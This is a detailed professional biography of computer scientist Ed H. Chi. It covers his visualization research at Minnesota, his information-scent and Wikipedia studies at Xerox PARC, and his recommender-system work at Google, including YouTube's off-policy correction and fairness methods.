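# Ed H. Chi: a professional biography

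## Who is Ed Chi, and what did he work on at Minnesota?

Ed Huai-hsin Chi (紀懷新) is a Taiwanese American computer scientist. As of August 2026, his website listed him as VP of Research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Chi, 2025). He began by working on ways to display data on screens, then studied how people find their way around the web. He went on to lead research on the software that picks videos and apps for Google's users, and later worked on the company's language models. He and eight others wrote the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer.

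Four terms recur throughout this biography. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. Information visualization means drawing abstract data, such as the links between web pages, so that people can explore it by eye. A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user. A language model is a neural network that, once trained to predict text, can answer questions and hold conversations.

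### Education and adviser

Chi grew up in Taipei and moved to Minnesota in the ninth grade. He earned all three degrees at the University of Minnesota: a bachelor's in 1994, a master's in 1996 and a doctorate in computer science in 1999. Some biographical entries call the first two arts degrees, but Chi lists a B.S. and an M.S., as does his old department in the University of Minnesota's *Distinguished Alumni Award recipients*. The department's text follows Chi's own biography almost word for word, so it adds little independent evidence. Still, a department is unlikely to misstate its own graduate's degrees, so the first two were probably science degrees.

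Both texts also say that he finished the three degrees in six and a half years, which is consistent with the dates. His adviser signed the thesis in March 1999, so if Chi studied without a break, he would have started in autumn 1992 and had about two years for the bachelor's degree.

That adviser was John Riedl, whose research group, GroupLens, made its name with recommender systems. Riedl's first doctoral student, Paul Bieganski, became chief technical officer of Net Perceptions, the company that the University of Minnesota credits with the product recommendations on Amazon.com. It would be tempting to trace Chi's later work at Google straight back to this, but his papers from the Minnesota years are about something else. Riedl had also brought computer scientists together with microbiologists, and Chi started on that side. Chi, in *Publications*, lists several items from 1995 on processing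 gene fragments from *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists use as a test organism. (One newsletter article asks whether ELVIS lives in Minnesota's *Arabidopsis* databank, with the name spelled out in genetic code.)

Chi's first visualization papers, in 1995 and 1996, turned the results of gene sequence searches into pictures. A biologist with an unknown gene sequence can search a database for similar sequences and use the matches to guess more quickly what the gene's protein does. One of Chi's displays plotted each match in three dimensions, with its position along the sequence on one axis and its similarity score on another.

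### Spreadsheets with pictures in the cells

In his doctoral thesis, *A Framework for Information Visualization Spreadsheets* (1999), Chi proposed a spreadsheet with a whole visualization in each cell, so that people could compare many searches. Each cell holds an entire data set, the criteria for selecting from it, and the settings for viewing it. Instead of arithmetic formulas, the spreadsheet uses operators that can filter a data set, rotate a picture or subtract one data set from another. As in an ordinary spreadsheet, a cell may depend on other cells, and the program updates it when they change.

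The user benefits by selecting a row and applying one operator to all of it. All the pictures in the row then turn, zoom or filter together, so the user compares pictures that have been changed in the same way. The cells are linked only while they are selected; afterwards, the user can change each one separately.

Chi's trial of the spreadsheet on the Xerox.com web site shows why operations between cells matter. He wanted to know how visitors' habits had changed between periods. He couldn't see the change when he mapped each period's usage directly onto a drawing of the site, but it showed quickly when he subtracted one usage pattern from the other and drew the result.

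Chi built a prototype for gene-sequence reports and then a general system, which he also applied to tables of numbers that change over time and to the workings of geometric algorithms. Marc Levoy's Spreadsheet for Images had already put images in a grid of this kind, and Chi discusses it in his thesis. In *PhD Thesis*, Chi names four publications behind the dissertation. He is the first author of each, Riedl is a co-author of all four, and Phillip Barry and Joseph Konstan of the same department are co-authors of three. Chi, Riedl, Barry and Konstan are also the named inventors on a patent, *Visualization spreadsheet*, which Barry, Chi and colleagues (2002) obtained for the university.

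Chi claims in his thesis that such a tool can cut an analysis cycle from days or weeks to hours or minutes. He planned to evaluate it by building applications, walking through analysts' tasks and fitting his model to existing techniques. The plan did not include a timed comparison with other tools, so the claimed time savings are best read as a description of his experience with the system.

### The data state model

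Putting pictures in cells created a problem that numeric spreadsheets mostly avoid, because their users see the data itself. A visualization has both data (which Chi calls the "value") and a picture of it (the "view"), and an operation may change one without changing the other. His example is filtering in HomeFinder, an earlier program for searching houses for sale. The command to filter out expensive houses seems to have two meanings, since the user may want a new, smaller data set or may only want to hide some dots for a moment.

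Chi and Riedl's answer was to ask where an operation happens on the way from value to view. They started from a pipeline by Stuart Card, a researcher at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto, where Chi had become an intern in 1997. Chi expanded it into what he called the data state model, which has four stages:

1. **Value**: the raw data.
2. **Analytical abstraction**: processed data that contain everything the picture will need, but not yet in a form that anyone can draw.
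3. **Visualization abstraction**: information that at least one known technique can put on the screen.
4. **View**: the finished picture, which the user looks at and interprets.

Three transformations carry data from each stage to the next. The *data transformation* extracts an analytical abstraction from the raw data. The *visualization transformation* reduces this to something drawable, often by cutting the number of dimensions, because a screen can show only a few at a time. The *visual mapping transformation* then produces the picture. All other operators work within a stage, changing its contents but not its format. With one kind of operator for each of the four stages and the three transformations between them, there are seven kinds in total.

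The thesis applies this to the Xerox web site, which had roughly 7,500 HTML pages and another 8,000 items. Chi had daily records of the site's links and usage from April 1997 to May 1998. The value is the collection of pages. An operator within this stage might keep only the pages that mention Hewlett-Packard, and the result is still a collection of pages.

Extracting the links turns the pages into a graph, with pages as points and links as lines. This graph is the analytical abstraction, and here too the user can cut it down, for instance to the pages within three levels of the home page. The Xerox site had on the order of 10,000 pages, and a graph of that size is very hard to draw. Chi reports that even about 100 points cause trouble.

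So the program then turns the graph into a tree by breadth-first traversal. It starts at the home page, takes all the pages one click away, then those two clicks away, and so on, attaching each page where it first appears. The tree leaves out many links, which Chi's system stored and showed to users who asked for details. He could accept the loss because the site was strongly hierarchical. On a site without a clear hierarchy, the same step would lose more of the important structure.

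The tree is the visualization abstraction, and there are several ways to draw it. A Cone Tree arranges the branches as cones in three dimensions. A Disk Tree lays them out on a flat circle, which leaves the third dimension free for markers that show other information, such as how closely pages are related. Rotating the picture and zooming in on a page are operators within the view.

Other kinds of data go through the same steps. The table shows the web site alongside two more examples from the thesis. The table's second example uses multidimensional scaling, which places similar documents near each other in a space with few dimensions. The third uses Delaunay triangulation, which joins scattered points into a mesh.

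| Step | Web site | Text documents | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Web pages | Documents | Seed number |
| Data transformation | Extract links | Compute word vectors | Generate points in 3D |
| Analytical abstraction | Graph | Word vectors | Set of points |
| Visualization transformation | Breadth-first traversal | Multidimensional scaling | Delaunay triangulation |
| Visualization abstraction | Tree | Surface | Tetrahedra |
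| Visual mapping transformation | Disk Tree or Cone Tree | Coloured hills and valleys | Transparent or edge-only drawing |

### What programmers got from it

Chi broke down many published techniques in this way in his thesis, and did the same in a 2000 paper, *A Taxonomy of Visualization Techniques using the Data State Reference Model*. Earlier taxonomies had often sorted techniques by the kind of data they suit. A programmer could look up the techniques for displaying hierarchies, but learned little about how to implement them. Chi's breakdown lists the steps in each technique, so programmers can see which ones they can reuse. For example, breadth-first traversal will make a tree out of any graph, and a Cone Tree will draw any hierarchy, whether or not it came from a web site.

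Programmers can also predict how an operator will behave from its place in the sequence. Operators near the view act on lines and polygons regardless of the underlying data, so the same rotation code can serve every application. Users can also control these operators directly with a mouse, because there is a picture to manipulate. Operators near the value depend on the format of the particular data and are harder to control by pointing. Some of them belong outside the visualization program. For example, merging two data sets may be a single database command.

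Addition, for example, can happen at several stages with different results. Adding two views combines the pixels of two finished images into a flat image. Adding one stage earlier combines two lists of polygons, and the user can still rotate the result. If the program adds the raw data, it has to run the whole sequence again, and the new picture may look quite unlike either of the old ones. Chi wants programmers to treat these as separate operators. He also splits filtering into a value-filter and a view-filter, which resolves the HomeFinder puzzle. This makes the list of commands longer, but Chi accepted that because he thought a system for many kinds of data would have a complicated list anyway, and that ambiguous commands confuse users more.

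### Data states and data flows

Most visualization systems of the 1990s, such as AVS and IBM Data Explorer, used the data flow model. Their users built a diagram with boxes for processes and arrows for the data moving between them. Chi's model instead uses boxes for data and arrows for processes. This raises the question of whether either model can describe visualizations that the other cannot.

Chi proved that the two models are equally expressive, by which he means that for anything you can build with one, you can build something with the other that gives the same output for every input. His proof shows how to convert one kind of diagram into the other. Each arrow becomes a box, and each box becomes a set of arrows, one for each pairing of an incoming arrow with an outgoing one. A box with one arrow in and three out therefore becomes three arrows. A path that runs *box, arrow, box* in the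 old diagram runs *arrow, box, arrow* in the new one, but it still passes through the same processes and data in the same order, so the output is the same.

The proof requires the data flow diagram to have a separate arrow for every data set, although in ordinary use two data sets may pass through the same arrow one after the other. It also treats each process as a function of a single input, so an operator like subtraction must receive its two data sets bundled as one.

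Data flow systems and spreadsheets have equal expressive power, so the choice between them depends on how they will be used. A data flow system suits someone who already knows which picture they want and needs to assemble the steps, while a spreadsheet helps someone who does not yet know what to look for, because it keeps the intermediate results on the screen. A data flow user also has to wire up the connections by hand to repeat one operation on a whole row. But Chi concedes that the spreadsheet is clumsy for building a single complex picture and a poor choice where one view of the data is enough. He published the comparison as a conference paper in 2002, and Kluwer published his book on the framework, *A Framework for Visualizing Information*, in April of that year.

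### Recognition

The work won its main prize in 2018. According to IEEE VIS's *Test of Time Awards* (2018), the annual visualization conference gave its 20-year award for information visualization to Chi and Riedl's 1998 paper, *An Operator Interaction Framework for Visualization Systems*, which had introduced the operator framework before the thesis was finished. The three-member committee, chaired by Melanie Tory, credited the paper with providing a foundation for understanding interaction, because it tied users' actions to stages of the pipeline and so helped designers and users predict the effects of those actions. The committee also noted the paper's many citations, including recent ones.

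The committee described the paper as "contributing to the visualization reference model", which fairly leaves room for others' contributions. The pipeline came from Card, who published his own version of the model with Jock Mackinlay and Ben Shneiderman in 1999. Chi's 2000 taxonomy is a separate paper and did not win. According to the full IEEE VIS record, the 20-year award for that year's conference went to Polaris, Chris Stolte, Diane Tang and Pat Hanrahan's system for exploring databases.

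In 2023 Chi also received the Distinguished Alumni Award from Minnesota's computer science department, which gives it every two years for contributions to computer science. The award notice covers his whole career, starting with his work at Google, and refers to his visualization research once, when it mentions the Test of Time award.

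## What did he find out about web users at Xerox PARC?

Xerox PARC hired Chi in 1999, two years after he started there as an intern. He worked in its User Interface Research group until 2007, becoming a senior research scientist in 2005. He then ran the Augmented Social Cognition group as area manager until he left for Google in 2011.

In his thesis he had drawn pictures of how visitors moved around Xerox.com. In the first group he tried to explain such movements by working out what visitors were looking for. The second group studied how social computing systems, in which many people produce or filter content together, help groups remember, think and reason.

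### Information scent

People looking for a web page have to choose links before seeing what is behind them. Information scent means the cues, such as the words of a link, that they use to judge whether a path leads to what they want. In the formal definition, though, the scent is the user's imperfect impression of how valuable a source is and how much effort it will take to reach.

The idea comes from information foraging theory, which compares people searching for information to animals searching for food. In *information scent*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen credits Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card with developing the theory at PARC in the 1990s. Pirolli remained its main author. He wrote 30 of the 449 papers on the theory up to 2023, according to a count cited by the usability site UX Tigers.

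Nielsen also writes that Chi and his colleagues gave scent "a computational spine" in 2001. That is a little generous, since *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) had already compared a computer model with the behaviour of real users. But those users were browsing clusters of documents in a special program. Chi contributed a method that ran on ordinary web sites, using their own text and links.

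### From a goal to a path

In 2001 Chi, Pirolli, James Pitkow and Kim Chen, a summer intern, described two algorithms in *Using Information Scent to Model User Information Needs and Actions*. One predicts where users with a given goal will go, and the other estimates users' goal from the path they took. Chi, Pirolli and Pitkow had sketched both a year earlier in a paper about a visualization system.

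To predict paths, an analyst enters the goal as a list of keywords, such as "migraine" and "treatment", and chooses a starting page. The program weights each word on the site by TF.IDF, a standard measure that is high for words that are frequent on one page but rare across the collection. It takes the words in or around each link, looks up their weights and multiplies them by the weights in the goal. Finally, it scales the scores so that the links leaving any one page add up to 1. A link with a score of 0.75 should attract three quarters of the users who follow a link from that page.

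Many links at the time were pictures, which the program couldn't read, so it used the words on the linked page instead. This is practical, but it gives simulated users information that real users don't have. As written, the procedure does this for every link that scores zero, including links whose text is readable but unhelpful. The program could therefore steer its users through a badly labelled link that real people would pass over, and so miss the kind of fault a designer would want to find.

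The program then sends simulated users through the site by spreading activation, a technique from research on human memory:

A(t) = α S A(t − 1) + E

Here A(t) is the amount of traffic on each page at step t, S is the table of link scores, and E marks the page where users arrive. The paper describes α, a number between 0 and 1, as the share of users who drop out between steps, but in the formula a higher α means that more users continue.

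In an invented example, a site's home page links to Products, with a score of 0.25, and to Support, with a score of 0.75. Support links only to Drivers. Products and Drivers have no outgoing links, and α is 0.8.

| Step | Home | Products | Support | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

At step 2, Support receives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. At step 3, Drivers receives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Home stays at 1 because E adds a new batch of users at every step. Further steps change nothing, so the prediction is that 48 of every 100 arrivals will reach Drivers.

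### From a path to a goal

Chi and colleagues used the plain map of links to infer a user's goal from a path. They couldn't simply run this calculation backwards, because the link scores in S already depend on the goal, which is unknown here. They start from the pages that the user has visited, give more weight to the most recent ones, and can reduce the weight of pages that everybody visits, such as a site's front page. Activation spreads from these pages along the links. The program then multiplies the result by the word weights to get a ranked list of keywords.

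In their worked example, a visitor goes from Sun's home page to the Java home page and then to a page on the Java API. The last page counts about seven times as much as the first. Without spreading, the top keywords are "Java" (27.5), "API" (20.1) and "Home" (10.1), which describe the visit fairly well. After one round of spreading, "Home" overtakes "API". Spreading along the links brings in pages that the visitor might want next, but it can also make the visitor's goal less clear.

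The team used this research in a tool that suggested pages to people based on their interests, several years before Chi worked on recommender systems at Google.

### Did the predictions hold up?

The 2001 paper tested path prediction on 19 web sites ranging from 27 to about 12,000 pages. For each site, the researchers chose a goal and took the ten pages where the most simulated users ended up. A human judge rated each page's relevance to the goal from 0 to 10, without knowing which version of the algorithm had picked it.

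The version that combined link text with the text of the destination page scored 7.54 on average, compared with 6.69 for destination text alone and 5.20 for link text alone. The last figure is misleading because the program could not fully extract the link text on eight of the sites, and the average appears to count those as zeros. On the other eleven sites, link text alone averaged about 9.1 and the combined version about 7.7. Link text alone scored higher on nine of those eleven, tied on one and scored lower on one, a small courier company's site. So link text alone usually worked better where the program could extract it, and adding destination text helped mainly where it couldn't.

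To test the reverse algorithm, eight PARC researchers and consultants read ten real six-page paths through Xerox.com and rated keyword summaries of them on a five-point scale. Summaries that matched the path averaged 4.58, while those that didn't averaged 1.97. When asked to pick the best summary for each path, the raters chose the one the algorithm had produced for it 5.6 times out of 10, compared with the 1 in 10 expected by chance.

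These are good results, but they answer a narrower question than the paper's title suggests. The judge rated whether the simulated users reached relevant pages, not whether real users would go there. The eight raters judged whether the keywords described the pages, and nobody asked the original visitors what they had wanted.

### Bloodhound

The next step was to compare the simulation with real people, and PARC already had tools for recording them. In *Information Scent as a Driver of Web Behavior Graphs*, Card, Pirolli and colleagues (2001) had logged users' browser actions in detail in the laboratory. Chi was the first of ten authors on *The bloodhound project* (Chi, Rosien and colleagues, 2003), which turned the path simulation into a push-button usability test and checked it against 244 people in 1,385 sessions on four web sites. Bloodhound calculates the probability that users with a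 given goal will reach the right page, so that a company can look for navigation problems without paying for user testing.

Fu and Pirolli describe how the study worked in *SNIF-ACT*, a 2007 paper that reused part of the data. Participants downloaded a recording program and did the tasks wherever they liked. Each person had eight questions to answer, each on a particular site, such as how to stop spam in a Yahoo email account. They could give up at any time, and were not supposed to use the site's search box because the researchers wanted to study navigation.

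Bloodhound's predicted traffic correlated strongly with real traffic on about a third of the tasks, and moderately on most of the others. The predictions are accurate enough to be useful for finding the worst problems on a site, but not to replace testing with people.

Participants found the answer in 265 of 358 usable sessions on Yahoo's help pages, but in only 86 of 232 on PARC's internal site. Although the participants were PARC employees, none of them succeeded on four of the eight PARC tasks, including finding the download page for the latest DataGlyph Toolkit, a piece of PARC's own software.

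Fu and Pirolli also used the data to compare three of their own models, and the results suggest what a simulation based only on scent leaves out. The table gives each model's R², the share of the variation in clicks across links that the model accounts for.

| Model | Yahoo help | PARC internal site |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the page only | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Strongest scent, wherever it is | 0.62 | 0.35 |
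| Reads links in order and may settle for a good one | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The fits probably look somewhat better than they should, because Fu and Pirolli excluded the least visited pages. Still, scent predicted clicks better than position did, and a model that used both predicted them better than either alone. People tended to choose a reasonably good link near the top and miss a better one further down. In 2001, Chi and his colleagues had listed a link's position as a possible cue, but their calculation used only words.

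Chi also built scent into tools for readers. His publication list includes ScentTrails, a 2003 system with Christopher Olston for combining browsing with searching, and a 2007 paper with Card and others on reorganizing a book's index and highlighting passages around a reader's interests. (It also includes a 2005 article on wearable force sensors in martial arts.)

### Who writes Wikipedia?

With the Augmented Social Cognition group, Chi moved from studying people who look for information to studying people who produce it together. He and Bongwon Suh co-authored the group's two best-known Wikipedia papers, both from 2007, and the Mechanical Turk study that followed, all with Aniket Kittur as first author.

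*He Says, She Says* examined about 58 million revisions from Wikipedia's history up to mid-2006 to measure how much work went into articles and how much into other activities, such as discussions, rules and removing vandalism. The share of edits made to articles fell from more than 90% in 2001 to about 70% in 2006. Wikipedia was still growing fast, but its editors were spending a rising share of their effort on coordinating with each other.

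In the same paper, the researchers tried to measure conflict. Wikipedia's editors can tag an article as controversial, so the researchers counted how many of an article's revisions carried the tag. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict this count from simple statistics, and it accounted for about 90% of the variation. The strongest predictor of conflict was a large number of edits to an article's discussion page. After accounting for the number of edits, having many different editors predicted less conflict. The researchers trained the model only on tagged articles, so its accuracy on disputes that nobody tagged is less certain.

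They also mapped an article's editors based on reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, to see who was fighting whom. Editors who had reverted each other moved apart on the map, which made opposing camps visible.

*Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd* addressed a dispute about who does most of the work on Wikipedia. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, had said that a small core of committed users made most of the edits. The researchers found that this had been true but was becoming less so. Administrators' share of all edits fell from more than half in the early years to about a tenth by 2006. The share made by the most prolific editors fell as well. The result also held when the researchers measured how many words each edit changed instead of counting all edits equally.

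Wikipedia's elite editors kept working, but many occasional editors joined them, and their small contributions added up. Chi and his colleagues found a similar shift on del.icio.us, a site for sharing bookmarks, and suggested that such systems may need a committed core at first, before ordinary users take over most of the work. Two sites are not much evidence for a general rule, and edit counts do not show whose text survives.

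### Paying strangers to judge articles

Studies of this kind often need people to rate things, which is slow and expensive in a laboratory. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for a few cents, was cheaper. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies with Mechanical Turk* (2008), Kittur, Chi and Suh tested whether the answers were any good by having workers rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles and comparing the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

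In the first experiment, workers rated each article on several scales and wrote a comment on how to improve it. The 58 workers supplied 210 ratings within days, but nearly half of the responses had comments that were empty, copied or meaningless. A few people submitted most of these. The workers' average ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with the administrators' (r = 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

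In the second experiment, the researchers kept the same articles but changed the task. Before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections, and give a few keywords that summarized it. The researchers could check these answers. More importantly, workers had to look at the article to answer honestly, so cheating took nearly as much effort as doing the job.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
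|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings | 210 | 277 |
| Invalid responses | 49% | 3% |
| Median time per task | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The fall in junk responses is large and convincing. The better agreement with the administrators is less convincing, because with only 14 articles, a rise in correlation from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be chance. Even at 0.66, the crowd's ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in the experts' ratings (0.66² ≈ 0.44). The paper's practical lesson, to include questions with checkable answers that make people do the work, doesn't depend on that correlation.

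### Twitter

In 2010 Chi's group published two studies of Twitter. In *Want to be Retweeted?*, Suh, Lichan Hong, Pirolli and Chi asked why users pass some tweets on to their followers and ignore others. They analysed 74 million tweets and found that those with links or hashtags were more likely to spread. Tweets were also more likely to spread if their author had more followers, followed more people, or had an older account. The number of tweets the author had posted didn't usefully improve the prediction. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding a hashtag to a tweet would help it spread.

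*Short and Tweet*, with Jilin Chen as first author and Chi as last, describes 12 recommendation engines that the researchers built to pick web links for Twitter users. The engines differed in where they found candidate links, how they modelled the user's interests, and whether they treated shares by people in the user's network as votes for a link. Twitter users rated 72% of the best engine's links as interesting, compared with 33% for the baseline.

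The best engine took links from the people followed by those the user followed, compared them with the user's own tweets, and counted votes. This was a small recommender system, and Chi later worked on much larger ones at Google. Chen and Hong both appear repeatedly as co-authors on Chi's publications from his Google years.

### CHI 2012 and the CHI Academy

Much of this work appeared at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Chi and Kristina Höök co-chaired the technical program of CHI 2012. The general chair was Joseph Konstan, Chi's co-author on the spreadsheet papers at Minnesota. In 2018, seven years after Chi joined Google, he was elected to the CHI Academy, an honorary group for people who have made substantial contributions to the field, by SIGCHI, the professional society behind the conference.

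## How did he come to lead recommender research at Google?

Chi joined Google in February 2011 as a staff research scientist. Some biographical entries say he reported directly to Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook and then a director of research at the company. That is plausible, but Chi's *Curriculum Vitae* does not name a manager.

His first work there continued what he had done at PARC. Google+, the social network Google opened in 2011, let users sort their contacts into "circles" and choose who saw each post. In *Talking in Circles* (2012), Sanjay Kairam, Chi's intern the year before, studied this selective sharing with Chi and two colleagues, using logs, surveys and interviews. They found that active users often shared selectively, with separate circles for different parts of their lives, for closer and more distant contacts, and for particular interests.

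Chi's team also built features for Google+. One suggested friends by triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a friend in common to become friends. Another recommended popular posts. From 2015 he led a team that worked on YouTube and the Google Play app store. The topics of his talks changed accordingly, from social computing in a 2012 keynote to improving user experience with machine learning by 2016.

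Chi says he was promoted to principal scientist in October 2017, when he was leading 70 people in Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team, and to Distinguished Scientist in April 2021, by which time the group had 120 people. His Google Research staff profile, *Ed H. Chi*, confirms the second title but gives no date, so both dates rest on his own account.

Several researchers behind the group's best-known papers, including Alex Beutel, Zhe Zhao and Jiaqi Ma, had been Chi's interns. His name usually appears at or near the end of the author list, where computer scientists often put the head of a team.

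### Learning from an old recommender's logs

In YouTube's recommender, several programs called candidate generators each pick some videos out of millions, and a ranking model then scores and orders these candidates. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a new way to train a candidate generator. The team presented it at a conference in February 2019. Minmin Chen, Beutel and Paul Covington contributed equally, and Chi was the last of the six authors.

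They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Here an action is recommending a video, and the reward depends on what the user does next. The reward is zero if the user doesn't click the video.

A recommender has to learn from people's reactions to real recommendations, whereas a chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. YouTube did not want to show people random videos, so the team trained the program mostly on logs from earlier recommenders. Those logs contain many reactions to the videos that the earlier recommenders showed often, and none to the videos they didn't show.

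Chen and colleagues showed the harm in a simulation with ten items, where item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 a reward of 2, and so on. The old recommender chose the lowest-reward items most often. Without a correction, the new one learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old one chose it. The table shows the results for four of the items.

| Item | Reward | Old recommender | New, uncorrected | New, corrected |
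|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 9.1% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |

The uncorrected recommender chooses the best item no more often than the worst. Its average reward is 5.5, which is better than the old recommender's 4 but no better than choosing at random.

The correction gives each logged example a weight:

weight = π(a|s) / β(a|s)

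Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new recommender would show video *a* to a user in state *s*, and β(a|s) is the probability that the old one would. The state is the user's recent history and situation. If the old recommender showed a video with probability 0.005 and the new one would show it with probability 0.02, each logged reaction to that video counts 0.02 / 0.005 = 4 times. If the old probability was 0.1, each reaction counts 0.2 times. The weighted log then resembles the one the new recommender would have produced.

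Nobody had recorded β, and the logs came from many recommenders, some of which the team did not control. The team therefore trained a second output of the same neural network to predict which videos those recommenders would show. It also ignored the effect of each recommendation on the user's later states, which introduced a small bias but made training more stable. It capped the weights at about 20, because a huge weight can make the program learn too much from one chance click. When the team raised the cap to about 148 in a later test, people spent 0.52% less time watching.

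### Filling a page

With this correction alone, the program learns to put nearly all its probability on the single best video. But YouTube shows a page of videos, so the second-best and third-best matter too. The team's new idea was to train for the chance that a video appears anywhere on the page. If the program draws *K* times, that chance is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Its rate of change with respect to π gives an extra multiplier for the weight:

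λ = K(1 − π)^(K − 1)

If K is 16, the video above, with π = 0.02, has a 28% chance of appearing. Its multiplier is 16 × 0.98^15 ≈ 11.8, which raises the total weight from 4 to about 47. Once π reaches 0.3, the video is almost certain to appear and the multiplier falls to 0.08, so the program stops promoting it and gives others a chance. The calculation assumes that a user responds to at most one video on the page and that a video's value doesn't depend on its neighbours, neither of which is strictly true on YouTube.

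The team tested its changes on YouTube's users one after another.

| Change | Compared with | Time spent watching | Videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some random choice, including in the training data | Always picking the likeliest videos | +0.07% | Not given |
| Standard correction | No correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

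The standard correction worked as the simulation had predicted. It nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the old model's favourites, so the system was less likely to keep promoting a video merely because it had promoted it before. The Top-K version produced the larger gain in watching time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved system became the baseline for the next test, so the gains can't be added together.

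A 0.85% gain in time spent is valuable on a site of YouTube's size, but the paper moves rather quickly from that to conclusions about users' enjoyment and long-term satisfaction. The "long term" reward covered only 4 to 10 hours. Chi later published work with Minmin Chen on rewarding user satisfaction directly and on finding early signs that people will return to the site months later.

Outside YouTube, the evidence for the correction is mixed. In *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021), the correction did not improve the standard ranking score for clicks or purchases. On a score adjusted for which items the old recommender tended to show, it helped with clicks but not purchases. This test estimated β more crudely, using only how often each item appeared. The standard score also comes from logged behaviour, so it may favour a program that imitates the old recommender.

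Researchers still build on the method. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the weights over several steps of a session, whereas Chen and colleagues used only the current step's weight.

### Predicting several reactions at once

If the ranking model predicts only clicks, it will promote videos with misleading titles, so it also needs to predict whether people will keep watching or press "like". Training one network to make all these predictions takes little compute, but improving one prediction can make another less accurate.

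Ma, Zhao, Chi and three colleagues offered a compromise in 2018, the multi-gate mixture-of-experts model. It contains several small networks, called experts, which all the predictions share. Each prediction has its own "gate", which decides how much weight to give each expert for the case at hand:

f_k(x) = Σ g_k,i(x) f_i(x)

For input *x*, f_i is the output of expert *i*, and g_k,i is its weight in prediction *k*. The weights for each prediction add up to 1. For example, if two experts produced 2 and 10, a gate for clicks that weighted them 0.9 and 0.1 would give 2.8, while a gate for likes that weighted them 0.3 and 0.7 would give 7.6. Another small network turns each result into a prediction. Related predictions can therefore share experts, while conflicting ones can use different experts.

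In 2019 Zhao, Chi and colleagues described a YouTube ranking system that used this design to choose which video to suggest next. It predicted both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes. Chi's group later had to deal with YouTube ranking models that had grown so large that training sometimes failed, with errors rising instead of falling, according to Google Research's summary of a paper on the problem. Another follow-up, from 2023, adapts multi-task ranking to short-video feeds, where there may be no click to predict.

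### Fairness between groups of items

A recommender can also favour some groups of items over others. If a social network ranks one group's posts too low, for example, fewer people will see them. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure and reduce this bias. Its eleven authors included Jilin Chen, who was first author of the Twitter recommendation study at PARC, and Chi, who was listed tenth.

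Their measure uses pairs of items that are both relevant to a user, who clicks only one. Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the model ranks the clicked item higher. They consider the model fair if this probability is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to. They compare only clicks that led to the same amount of engagement, so that the measure doesn't reward clickbait.

They also separated pairs within a group from pairs across groups, for a reason that an example from the paper makes clear. There are three items in group A and three in group B:

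- The user clicks A1, and the model's order is A2, A3, B1, **A1**, B2, B3.
- The user clicks B1, and the model's order is A1, A2, A3, **B1**, B2, B3.

In both cases the clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from the other group, while B1 ranks above none. Only the comparison across groups shows that the second ranking puts all of group B at the bottom.

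To collect fair comparisons, Beutel and colleagues ran an experiment on a small share of requests. They showed two randomly chosen relevant items in random order in the second and third positions, so that the recommender's ranking would not affect which item users clicked.

They then added a penalty to the model's training:

total loss = prediction error + |Corr(A, B)|

For each pair, *A* is the model's score for the clicked item minus its score for the other one, and *B* is the clicked item's group. If the model ranks clicked items more accurately in one group than in the other, *A* and *B* are correlated and the penalty grows. Training needs group labels only for these pairs, which was useful because the team knew the group of only a small percentage of items and so could not adjust the rankings afterwards.

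The team tested the penalty on a large, unnamed Google recommender, using a sensitive group that made up about 0.2% of items. The table shows how much more accurate the model was for items outside the group.

| Pairs compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

These are ratios, because the paper does not report the actual accuracies. If accuracy had been 60% for the small group, for instance, a 35.6% advantage would have meant about 81% for everything else.

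The penalty nearly closed the gap it targeted, but partly by lowering accuracy for other items. The small group's items also now appeared more often than their click rates alone would justify. Beutel and colleagues considered this an acceptable trade-off for showing those items to the people who wanted them. Overall engagement did not change in most live experiments, though a large change would have been surprising with such a small group.

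The method covers only the ranking stage, so it assumes the candidate generators have already made a fair selection and cannot add items they left out. Someone must also decide which groups matter and label some of their members. The basic version compares groups of items, not groups of users, and the penalty doesn't guarantee a fair result. Chi worked on some of these gaps in later papers, including one in 2020 on fairness without demographic labels and one in 2021 on recommenders with several components.

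### Recommending with a language model

The 2018 candidate generator has since changed a great deal. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) adapts a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to recommend YouTube videos. Chi is one of the paper's 23 authors, but not one of the 11 listed as core contributors.

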